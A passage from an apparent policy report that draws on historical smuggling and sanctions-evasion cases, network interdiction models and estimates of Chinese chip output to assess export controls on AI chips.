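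During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of military technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Control, or CoCom, which had 16 members in 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987). Its rules banned the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement. The Soviet navy wanted these tools to cut quieter submarine propellers.

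King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how the Soviet navy got four nine-axis milling machines. A Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB approached a small Japanese trading company, which approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. In 1981, Toshiba Machine agreed to supply the machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes. The Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the computers to control them.

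Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines were a permitted model with two independent axes. Kongsberg told its own ministry that the computers were for less advanced machinery, and labelled them as spare parts. Both ministries approved the exports. A second sale in 1983, worth $10.7 million, included four five-axis machines disguised as drilling machines.

The sellers didn't need a detour, because the check on the direct route was easy to pass. In the cost model, the licence requirement added only the effort of writing a false description. The machines were too big to hide, so an engineer who inspected them would probably have noticed the extra axes. Either ministry could also have disrupted the project alone, because the machines needed their controllers.

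The Soviet Union did use indirect routes for other purchases. Norwegian police found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold it 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. But these sales began years before the Toshiba deal, so they weren't a response to its closure. The case is good evidence of how a check can fail, but not of how much CoCom's controls reduced the trade, because it doesn't show how many machines the Soviets would have bought without them.

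King's College London gives two accounts of how the sale was discovered, and in neither did the licensing system catch it. In one, an employee of the Japanese trading company tried to blackmail colleagues and then reported the sale to CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence.

Japan then banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more in sales. The two deals had brought in about $28 million. If a firm keeps that $28 million even when it is caught, a $100 million penalty deters it only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 28%.

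### Where Russia's imports went

Western countries banned many exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the bans covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. The paper uses Russian customs records, which list both the country that shipped each item and the country that made it.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in banned imports with the change in permitted ones. Suppose banned imports fell from 100 to 40 while similar permitted imports fell from 100 to 90. The estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of 56% (1 − 40/90) rather than 60%, because some of the decline would have happened anyway. The comparison is fair only if, without the ban, the two groups would have changed at the same rate, as they did before the war.

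Direct imports of banned goods from the sanctioning countries fell by 55% on average, and by 72% by the end of 2023. Imports of the same kinds of products from ten friendlier places, including China, Turkey and Hong Kong, rose by 138%. This increase was mostly rerouting, since about two-thirds of it consisted of goods made in the sanctioning countries and only a little came from goods the friendlier places made themselves.

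Total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27%. Egorov and colleagues conclude that rerouting made up for about half of the direct loss. A second estimate, based on the month when a country first sanctioned each product, gives a smaller overall fall of 18%.

Company accounts support the finding that the shortage was real. Russian firms that had imported the banned goods before the war lost about 14% of their revenue relative to other firms. If unrecorded smuggling had replaced all of the banned goods, those firms should have done better.

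Sanctions reduced Russia's imports overall, but imports of the components that Ukrainian intelligence considers critical to Russian weapons did not fall significantly. Demand for these components probably rose sharply, so imports might have been higher without the bans, but the routes for the goods Russia needed most stayed open.

The route through Central Asia and the Caucasus attracted much of the early attention. In *The Eurasian roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) found that EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose as its direct exports to Russia fell. All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move from them to Russia with few checks.

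The later version of the study, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), uses monthly data from 2017 to 2023 and combines three comparisons: trade before and after the sanctions, sanctioned goods and other goods, and these three countries and the rest of the world. EU and British exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by roughly 25% to 45% more than exports of other goods. The new routes took two to four months to set up.

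About half of the extra exports were missing from the destination countries' import records. A lorry with papers for Kazakhstan drives through Russia on the way and can unload there. This is cheaper than sending the goods to Kazakhstan and back, as the cost model would predict. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had usually recorded about as many imports of certain vehicle parts as European countries recorded sending them. In 2022, they recorded only 30% of the amount European countries recorded sending.

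Overall, the extra trade through the three countries replaced less than 10% of the direct exports that Russia lost, but for more than 450 types of product it replaced over half. A route that replaces little trade overall can therefore still work very well for a particular buyer.

Chupilkin and colleagues also found signs that checks along the way helped. After the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, disappearances of those goods fell relative to those of other goods. Goods also went missing much less often on the way to neutral neighbours outside the customs union. Recorded imports of sanctioned goods fell relative to recorded exports by about 60% for the three members, compared with about 6% for the other neighbours. Chupilkin and colleagues suggest this is because border officials record goods leaving the customs union.

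Banks may also have acted as a shared checkpoint, because a smuggler can find another lorry more easily than another bank willing to risk a large fine. Rerouting was less common for types of goods that traders usually buy with letters of credit, which are payment guarantees that require banks on both sides to check the customer.

### Why trade records disagree

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so many studies, including *High-priority battlefield items and television sets* (Korhonen and Simola, 2024), use mirror statistics, which are its trading partners' records. The next table shows how three ways of sending the same 100 units to Russia would appear in the records if everyone filed the usual papers.

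| How the goods travel | Exporter's records | Kazakhstan's records | What the exporter's records suggest about Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 100 to Russia | None | It received 100 |
| Through Kazakhstan | 100 to Kazakhstan | 100 in, 100 out | It received nothing |
| "Lost" on the way to Kazakhstan | 100 to Kazakhstan | None | It received nothing |

In the last two cases, an analyst who used only the exporter's records would mistake displacement for a real fall. In the second case, adding the exporter's figure to Kazakhstan's would count the same goods twice. A gap between two countries' records can reveal the third case, but some gaps have ordinary causes. Goods sent in December may arrive in January, and import values usually include freight and insurance while export values don't. Chupilkin and colleagues therefore looked for a sudden change in the gap rather than the gap itself.

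Some records are also missing. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) left Kazakhstan and Belarus out of their analysis in *Working Around Sanctions* because those countries and Russia had gaps in their reporting.

These problems may partly explain why two studies disagree about Russia's imports of war-critical goods. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) finds that the value of imports of 50 types of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period. Emlinger and Lefebvre, using the same official list, find that other suppliers fully replaced the lost volume for 73% of the products.

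Both findings could be true if the products that Russia failed to replace were the expensive ones. But the data also differ. Risinger and Hilgenstock rely on exporters' records, which miss goods whose papers name another destination, while Emlinger and Lefebvre also have Russian declarations. When Egorov and colleagues repeated their analysis with exporters' records, they too found a larger fall in sanctioned imports. Estimates of the fall based on exporters' records alone are therefore probably too high.

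Rerouting is especially hard to see in a large trading hub. An extra $50 million of smuggled goods would raise imports by 50% in a country that normally imports $100 million, but by only 0.5% in a hub that imports $10 billion. For this reason, Risinger and Hilgenstock decline to attribute rising shipments to Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates to evasion. Hubs also cause the "Rotterdam effect", in which goods that are only passing through major ports inflate trade figures (*Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data*, 2025).

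Comparing sanctioned goods with permitted ones can understate the total effect of sanctions, because fear of future bans may also reduce trade in permitted goods. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) find in *Threat of Sanctions* that trade often fell months before sanctions took effect, and that it also fell in many goods that no country ever sanctioned.

### What the detours cost

*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) reports that the prices Russia paid for sanctioned goods rose even when it bought them from countries that hadn't imposed sanctions. Between 2021 and 2024, the prices of export-controlled goods from China rose by 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for others, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025).

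Price and quantity should be measured separately, because the value of a trade can rise while the quantity falls. Fortune reports that the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% over those three years, while the quantity fell by 13%, which means the price roughly doubled (1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2).

Other measures give very different results. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that in 2025 Russia paid about four times as much for war-critical goods from China as China's other customers did. But Russia's premium over world prices, across all its suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently. Some of the gap with China's other customers may reflect differences in quality, since Russia paid more than they did even before the invasion.

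Egorov and colleagues found no relative increase in the average price of sanctioned goods. A switch to cheaper suppliers could explain this. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that imports from sanctioning countries cost 78% more before the war than the same types of goods from elsewhere, and that prices from elsewhere then rose by 22%. On those averages, a Russian buyer who used to pay $178 for a European part might now pay $122 for a part from elsewhere that used to cost $100. The buyer would spend 31% less per part but get lower quality.

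Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that prices rose 122% for strategic goods from countries without sanctions. They attribute most of the general price increase to sellers taking larger profits, because higher freight and insurance costs explain only a small part of it. Buyers pay more whatever the cause, but large profits may also attract new middlemen, so a successful check can help create another route.

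The evidence supports the prediction that closing routes raises the evader's costs, but Russia continued to buy critical components at the higher prices.

### How one shipment exposed Khan's network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who helped his country develop uranium enrichment, also supplied nuclear technology to other countries through an international network of experts, suppliers and front companies. Laufer (2005) notes in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that the full extent of his activity is unknown.

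The network was international but depended on a few workshops. According to Dawn, investigators in Libya identified about half a dozen key workshops that made or assembled parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The network chose each workshop for the parts it could make. If only one could make a certain part, closing it would have delayed the whole order until the network found a replacement.

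A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, which passed through a hub in Dubai. In October 2003, authorities removed the factory's fourth shipment from the BBC China, a German-owned ship, in the Italian port of Taranto, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* by the British defence think tank RUSI.

The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* reports that the authorities knew where to look because the CIA had infiltrated the Malaysian company. If each of the four shipments had filled one container, a random search of one container in a hundred would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of them. A source at a shared point in the supply chain made a search at a distant port far more effective.

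The seizure also had consequences beyond the loss of the cargo. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, which helped investigators learn how the network operated and led to the arrest of many of its main members, including Khan, according to Albright and Hinderstein. The flow model would badly understate the value of this check because it would count only the centrifuge parts stopped.

It isn't clear how long the CIA waited before acting. Hundreds of documents collected by the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* project show suppliers and buyers communicating fairly openly, and Urs Tinner, a member of the network, checking the quality of aluminium for centrifuge parts. According to some reports, Tinner was working for the CIA by 2000 or 2001, but Swiss prosecutors date the formal relationship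 to 2003. If the earlier date is right, the agency may have let some goods through while it learned about the network.

No trade totals exist to show whether other suppliers took over Khan's business. The evidence that smuggling really fell is the break-up of the network and the end of Libya's programme. But Iran had already benefited. Albright and Hinderstein think it probably couldn't have developed centrifuge enrichment without the network's help, and arresting the suppliers didn't take that ability away.

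### Why seizing more cocaine may change little

Displacement is easiest to see in the cocaine trade. The area that traffickers used between South America and the United States grew from 2 million square miles in 1996 to 7 million in 2017. Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues built a simulation called NarcoLogic to test whether patrols caused the spread (*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, 2019).

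The simulation covers Central America month by month. Two trafficking organisations decide which sites to use, local traffickers divide shipments among the next sites along, and patrols choose which links between sites to watch. Long direct trips are the most profitable but also the riskiest. An organisation opens new sites after large losses and goes back to using fewer when losses are small.

The traffickers learn the risk on each link from experience. With the model's basic settings, a trafficker who has seen s seizures in n months estimates the monthly chance of a seizure as

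(s + 2)/(n + 2.5).

Traffickers' estimate of the seizure risk on a new link starts at 80%, so they are wary of using it. After ten months without a seizure, the estimate falls to 16%. With two seizures in those ten months, it would be 32%. A link therefore becomes attractive again when patrols stop.

Magliocca and colleagues compared their simulation with a US government database of known cocaine shipments from 2000 to 2014. It reproduced the southward shift of trafficking through Central America and roughly matched the recorded amounts in seven of the eight areas they examined. A version without the organisations' central planning did much worse, because local traffickers alone rarely moved to remote areas. This suggests that displacement depends partly on having someone who can see the whole network.

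They then increased the number of links the patrols could watch. The patrols seized more cocaine and the typical delivery became smaller, but the total value of the seizures didn't rise significantly above its usual level, and the number of active trafficking sites didn't fall. The rise in cocaine's price along the route helps explain why. In the model, a kilogram costs $4,500 in Panama and $4.46 more for each kilometre north, so it is worth about twice as much after 1,000 km. Traffickers can afford to lose large loads early in the journey if they protect the smaller, more valuable ones later on.

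The paper concludes that interdiction has made trafficking as widespread as it is. The simulation supports this as an explanation of where traffickers go, but it can't show whether patrols reduce the total amount of cocaine, because the amount entering the network is an input taken from the government's estimates. Traffickers in the model therefore never respond to losses by sending less.

The simulated patrols also follow a poor strategy by the standards of the earlier inspection games, because they return to the places where they have seized the most. Better patrols might have disrupted smuggling more, so the result is stronger evidence against chasing past seizures than against interdiction in general.

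Inflation-adjusted cocaine prices don't settle the question either. Wholesale prices in the United States have fallen a lot since 1980, which suggests that interdiction hasn't made cocaine scarce. But supporters of interdiction argue that prices are still higher than they would be in a legal market. To measure how much patrols raise the price, an analyst would need to know what it would be without them.

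### Which lessons carry over to AI chips

AI chips are valuable enough to make long detours worthwhile. A simulation in *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia* found that the incentive to re-export goods through neutral countries is strongest for high-end products. The profit per server alleged in the Keelung case would cover a lot of extra freight costs. So closing one transit country will probably move the trade to another, unless the new route also requires a hard-to-find buyer or a willing bank.

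The small number of chipmakers is a more hopeful feature. By 2025, China supplied 95% of Russia's reported imports of static converters, a common electrical component, but Risinger and Hilgenstock find that it couldn't replace Western suppliers of processors in the same way. Shipments from Hong Kong took their place, possibly carrying the same Western products. Advanced AI chips are more like the processors. As long as buyers need the original product, every route has to start with a few makers, as the milling machines did. (Domestic chips could change this.)

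The makers are therefore good places for a check, but the Toshiba case shows that a licence application isn't enough. Someone independent of the seller has to compare the description with the goods. For chips, the false statement is more often about the customer, so that person also has to investigate the buyer.

The estimate for Russia that rerouting replaced half of the lost trade is probably too low for AI chips. It averages over thousands of products, many of them ordinary industrial goods, and trade in the most critical components did not clearly fall. A government-backed AI developer may be just as determined as a weapons maker. If 90% of the reseller's traffic in the example moved to other routes, closing the reseller's route would reduce the evader's supply by only 15 thousand H100-equivalents a year.

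Trade statistics will also be less useful for chips than they were for vehicle parts in Armenia. Singapore and Malaysia have large lawful electronics trades in which a few thousand diverted servers could go unnoticed, and the customs category for processors includes both AI chips and much cheaper ones. This strengthens the case for tracking individual chips or servers. Losses were much smaller where officials recorded goods leaving Russia's customs union, which suggests that even a simple record of arrival could help.

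Smugglers may need only a few months to recover from a closure. If they replaced the reseller in the example after three months, they would lose 37.5 thousand H100-equivalents, a quarter of the route's annual capacity. A fixed plan that an agency reviews once a year would leave the new route open for the other nine months.

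## When does substitution defeat the checks?

A buyer who loses a smuggling route may stop smuggling and buy a substitute, most obviously a chip made in the buyer's own country. In the example network, this adds an arc from a domestic chipmaker straight to the restricted user. Suppose the arc costs 7 and can carry 120 thousand H100-equivalents a year (both figures are invented), and the inspector cannot place a check on it.

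| Budget | Cheapest cost, no domestic chips | Cheapest cost, with domestic chips | Flow, no domestic chips | Flow, with domestic chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 450 | 570 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 250 | 370 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 100 | 220 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 120 |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 120 |

The evader's lowest cost never exceeds 7 and the flow never falls below 120, however large the budget. Spending more after reaching these limits has no effect. The cost model reaches its limit with the first unit of budget, while in the flow model the second and third units remove as much compute as they did before.

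The cost floor also matters less to a large buyer. An evader who wants 250 thousand has to get at least 130 thousand from the old routes, so extra checks still raise its total cost, from 1,600 with no checks to 1,880, 2,040 and 2,140 with one, two and three units of budget. Substitution therefore defeats the checks on small buyers first, and on a large buyer only when the substitute can supply enough for that buyer too.

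An inspector who moves a team around at random has less to do, because an evader with one load can always get 120 from the domestic maker. The team only has to make the other routes no better than that, which it can do by visiting the reseller 20% of the time and the cloud operator 40% of the time. It is idle for the remaining 40%.

### Delaying a project

The inspector can't reach the domestic arc, but may be able to reach the inputs a domestic chipmaker needs, such as memory and machines. The inspector then needs to know how long it can delay the evader's project, which Brown, Carlyle and colleagues model as project interdiction in *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project*.

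In their network, each arc k is a task that takes tₖ weeks, and each node is a milestone. No task leaving a milestone can start until all the tasks leading into it are complete. The project therefore takes as long as its slowest chain of tasks, which is the longest route through the network. If sᵢ is the time of milestone i, a is the start, b is the finish, and interdicting task k delays it by dₖ, the inspector's problem is

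max over x [ min over s of s_b ], subject to sⱼ − sᵢ ≥ tₖ + dₖxₖ for every task k from i to j, sₐ = 0, and Σ rₖxₖ ≤ R.

This resembles the shortest-path dual with the inequality reversed, so each arc now sets a minimum rise in the numbers instead of a maximum.

In its basic form, planning how to delay a project is easier than planning how to stop a smuggler, who needs only one open route. The project has to finish every chain of tasks, so the inspector only has to make one chain very long. If every interdiction costs the same, a computer can find the best plan quickly even on a large network. The problem becomes strongly NP-complete if the evader can pay to speed up tasks. It becomes harder still if the evader can also switch technologies, because even the evader's best reply to a single plan is then hard to compute.

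Suppose an evader wants to build a large cluster from domestic chips. It needs memory (12 months) and processor dies (9 months), then has to package them together (3 months). Meanwhile, it builds a data centre (14 months). Once both the chips and the building are ready, installation takes another 3 months. The memory chain is the longest, at 12 + 3 + 3 = 18 months. The last column of the table shows what happens if the evader can use a simpler kind of memory that takes 14 months to obtain. (All these figures are invented.)

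| What the inspector delays | Finish, one kind of memory | Finish, two kinds of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| The first kind of memory, by 6 months | Month 24 | Month 20 |
| The dies, by 6 months | Month 21 | Month 21 |
| The data centre, by 8 months | Month 25 | Month 25 |

The data centre is the best target even though it wasn't on the longest chain at first. According to *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009), military planners usually miss such targets because they assume the best plan delays tasks on the longest chain. Being able to switch memory makes the memory a much worse target, but the evader needs the data centre whichever memory it uses.

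### The uranium project

Brown and colleagues applied the model to an imaginary country that wants a first small batch of uranium bombs. The project has about 200 tasks and 600 links between them. The country can enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, gas centrifuge or an aerodynamic process, and has $380 million to carry out and speed up its tasks. The inspector uses only mild measures, such as embargoes. The costs are fictitious.

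| Interdictions | Project length in weeks, $380 million | Project length in weeks, $480 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 260 |
| 1 | 316 | 312 |
| 2 | 350 | 340 |
| 3 | 352 | 352 |
| 4 | 368 | 368 |

These are the best plans the algorithm found. With three interdictions and the smaller budget, it could not rule out a plan that would extend the project to 374 weeks. The first interdiction adds more than a year, and later ones generally add less.

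With enough money, the three technologies produce enriched uranium in almost the same time, 192 to 196 weeks, so blocking only one would achieve little. But all three require "cascade loading", or filling the linked enrichment units with uranium gas, and every best plan the algorithm found delays that task. Because the task is so hard to avoid, keeping the interdictions secret adds little delay. In a version with two interdictions, the project takes 356 weeks if the country doesn't notice them and 348 if it sees them and adjusts.

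The budget limits favour the inspector because they apply separately to each technology, so a single interdiction can cover one task in each of the three. Brown and colleagues justify this by assuming that the inspector will know which technology the country has chosen before having to act. An agency that had to commit earlier would do worse. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* compares a version of the problem in which the inspector commits in advance with one in which the plan adapts as the project goes on.

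A country that bought enriched uranium, the hardest ingredient to make, would still need 208 weeks because it would have to build the facilities for turning that uranium into a weapon.

### Is delay the right measure for AI compute?

Measuring delay makes sense when a substitute will arrive eventually. If domestic chips will improve whatever the inspector does, no budget can stop the evader for good, but extra years may still be useful for negotiating or preparing defences. Measuring delay also draws attention to tasks that every technology needs, which the cost and flow models cannot identify.

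However, AI development, unlike a bomb project, has no fixed completion point. A bomb that is 90% complete is no use as a weapon, but a developer with 90% of the chips it wanted can start work and train for longer. A two-year delay also matters more if the leading competitors' models improve a lot in that time. Finally, the interdiction model gives the evader a fixed budget for speeding up tasks, but a government that sees its imports blocked may increase that budget.

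A flow limit does become a delay if the evader needs a particular number of chips. Suppose a project requires 600 thousand H100-equivalents. With no checks, the example network supplies them in just over a year. If the checks leave only the domestic arc, this takes five years, a delay of almost four. But if the domestic maker doubles its capacity every year, it delivers 120, 240 and 480 thousand in successive years and reaches the target after two and a half years, which reduces the delay to about a year and a half.

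It therefore seems best to use delay for specific milestones, such as a particular cluster or the first large domestic supply of advanced memory, and flow for the compute a developer can get in the meantime. Both results depend mainly on how much the domestic industry can make and how fast it is growing.

### How much can Chinese chipmakers supply?

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 total is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year but more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, as Epoch AI assumes elsewhere in its model, the whole industry will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

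Huawei's newest processor, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Much of the gap comes from manufacturing. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so its leading foundry, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC.

Defects make large chips especially expensive. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A that have none is e^(−DA). Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 35% for a 400-square-millimetre die, roughly the size used in the Ascend 950, and 18% for a 665-square-millimetre die, roughly the size used in the older 910C. Huawei may therefore have accepted smaller dies to get more working ones.

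SMIC probably has enough capacity even so. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies a month, and forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Memory is the tighter limit, and the next table gives Epoch AI's estimate of where Huawei gets it. The last column counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of the total to the 910C.

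| Processor and its memory | Units, 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR, with slower memory that China can make | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C, with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT, with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT, with smuggled foreign memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About 43% of this compute therefore depends on foreign memory. Most of that memory was already in China, beyond inspectors' reach, before 2026. Stopping all memory smuggling in 2026 would have removed only the compute in the last row, or about 5%. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it infers them from unusual increases in two distributors' revenue.

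Huawei is also using two kinds of memory, like the evader in the invented project. Half of its processors for 2026 use the slower memory. These processors suit the stage when a model reads the user's input, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic.

Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could then make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, still roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. On optimistic assumptions, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. At that level, closing every smuggling route would make little difference to China's total supply of AI compute.

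Huawei's next processor, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that this is three quarters early, but Huawei also admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. Its Chinese rivals compete for the same inputs. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware notes that it depends on SMIC for wafers and is also short of memory.

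Chinese chips work in large clusters and are becoming a substitute for Nvidia's, both for running finished models and for training new ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Training on such chips has been harder than running finished models. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since said it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

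### Stockpiles and licensed chips

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 ban. Each 910C processor needs eight, so the stacks were enough for about 1.6 million processors, or 1.3 million after packaging failures. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026, so the ban would take about two years to have its full effect.

Advance notice makes this problem worse by giving firms time to stockpile. In an invented example, a firm uses one shipment of memory a month and learns of a ban four months ahead. If it buys five shipments a month until the ban starts, it will have 16 months' supply in reserve. With one month's notice, it would have four months' supply. News of the memory ban leaked about four months early, so keeping it secret might have achieved more than many later checks on smuggling.

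Chips sold under export licenses are a different kind of substitute, because the inspector's own government decides how many to allow. In January 2026, the US began considering applications to export the H200, an older Nvidia chip, case by case. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster. Yet deliveries were still negligible in July (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had US permission for up to 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

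Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but did not say why, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the quarter's sales would be 80,000 chips, or about 9% of Huawei's output for the year.

In the example, a licensed arc that cost 5 and carried 50 thousand would end smuggling by buyers who needed no more than that. But a buyer who used every route would get 50 thousand more. Licensing therefore helps an agency that wants to reduce smuggling but hurts one that wants to limit its rival's compute.

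### Getting more from the same chips

A developer can also substitute better methods for chips. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says in passing, without a supporting measurement, that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400% a year. Taken literally, that means the same compute achieves five times as much after a year.

If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, and checks reduce a developer's yearly compute from C₀ to C₁, the developer reaches any given level of ability later by

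ln(C₀/C₁) / ln g years.

In the example, the checks can reduce the flow from 570 to no less than 120. If g is 5, this delays the developer by just under a year. If g is 2, the delay is about two years and three months.

Substituting better methods for chips matters most if the government fears one specific AI ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because any developer will eventually be able to build a model that has it. It matters less if the government wants to keep a lead, because better methods also help developers with more chips. A developer with a twentieth of its rival's compute still has a twentieth after both adopt the same methods. The gap narrows only if the developer with fewer chips finds better methods and keeps them to itself, but Chinese laboratories tend to publish theirs.

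### Do controls speed up domestic industry?

So far, the domestic arc has had the same capacity whatever the inspector does. Critics of export controls argue that blocking imports increases that capacity by giving domestic makers customers they wouldn't otherwise have. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026 and had a commercial interest, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

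Sales figures support the critics. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expected its AI processor revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from a claimed 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese suppliers had 41%. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient methods Chinese developers have published.

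Market share is weak evidence, however. If a country buys 95 foreign chips and 5 domestic ones, a complete import ban raises the domestic share to 100% even if local factories don't make any more chips. Huawei's rising revenue is better evidence that it is selling more, though a shortage also lets it charge more.

The critics' best argument may be about software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because leading developers use them heavily and report problems. Epoch AI suggests that controls could help Huawei's software improve in the same way by pushing Chinese developers onto its chips. It finds that this process has only just begun, that Huawei's software is still years behind, and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

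Supporters of the controls point to how little computing power China can produce. The Council on Foreign Relations projects that Huawei's total computing power will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if Huawei's production grows aggressively. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that the gap between China's demand for compute and its supply is still widening. China is short of advanced memory and advanced manufacturing, which the controls target, and that is hard to explain if the controls have mainly helped Chinese chipmakers. But Huawei's computing power could fall relative to Nvidia's even if the controls have made Huawei grow faster, because Nvidia is growing too.

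Nobody can observe what China's industry would have done without controls. The closest thing to a test came when the US allowed H200 exports in January 2026. If the controls were the main reason for buying domestic chips, relaxing them should have slowed the shift to those chips. But Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China by April, and AI Central reports that Beijing chose to direct demand towards domestic suppliers. Beijing may have pursued self-reliance anyway. Equally, the earlier controls may have already convinced it not to depend on American chips, in which case they were relaxed too late to show what they had caused.

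Comparing controlled goods with uncontrolled ones, as Egorov and colleagues did for Russia, doesn't settle the matter either. Most of the tools for bonding chips on top of each other are uncontrolled, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Huawei is betting on stacked chips. That suggests controls steer research towards uncontrolled technologies. But Chinese firms also had decades of experience in packaging chips, so they might have pursued stacking anyway.

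Even if controls do speed up domestic industry, they may reduce China's compute for years. Suppose the checks in the example remove all 450 thousand a year from the other routes, but cause domestic capacity to grow by 60% a year instead of 20%. The extra domestic output first exceeds 450 thousand in the fourth year. Counting all the compute since the checks began, the evader comes out ahead only in the sixth. If faster growth raised the rate only to 30%, the evader would need more than a decade. (These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

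The effect also depends on what the controls cover. Blocking finished chips gives Huawei more customers, but blocking memory and chipmaking machines limits how many it can supply. Blocking memory also gives CXMT more customers, which creates the same problem one step up the supply chain. The problem is least serious where the substitute takes longest to develop. Controls are therefore strongest on advanced lithography machines, which Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make itself until after 2030.

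## Do the checks now in force sit where the models would put them?

Until November 2026, US export rules applied to the chips themselves and mostly did not restrict who used them over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing capacity was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that wanted chips for its own data centre in Malaysia needed a licence, as BIS (2026) repeated in guidance in May, but no licence was needed if it rented the same chips from a Malaysian company.

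The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed that on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies at once while the public comments on it.

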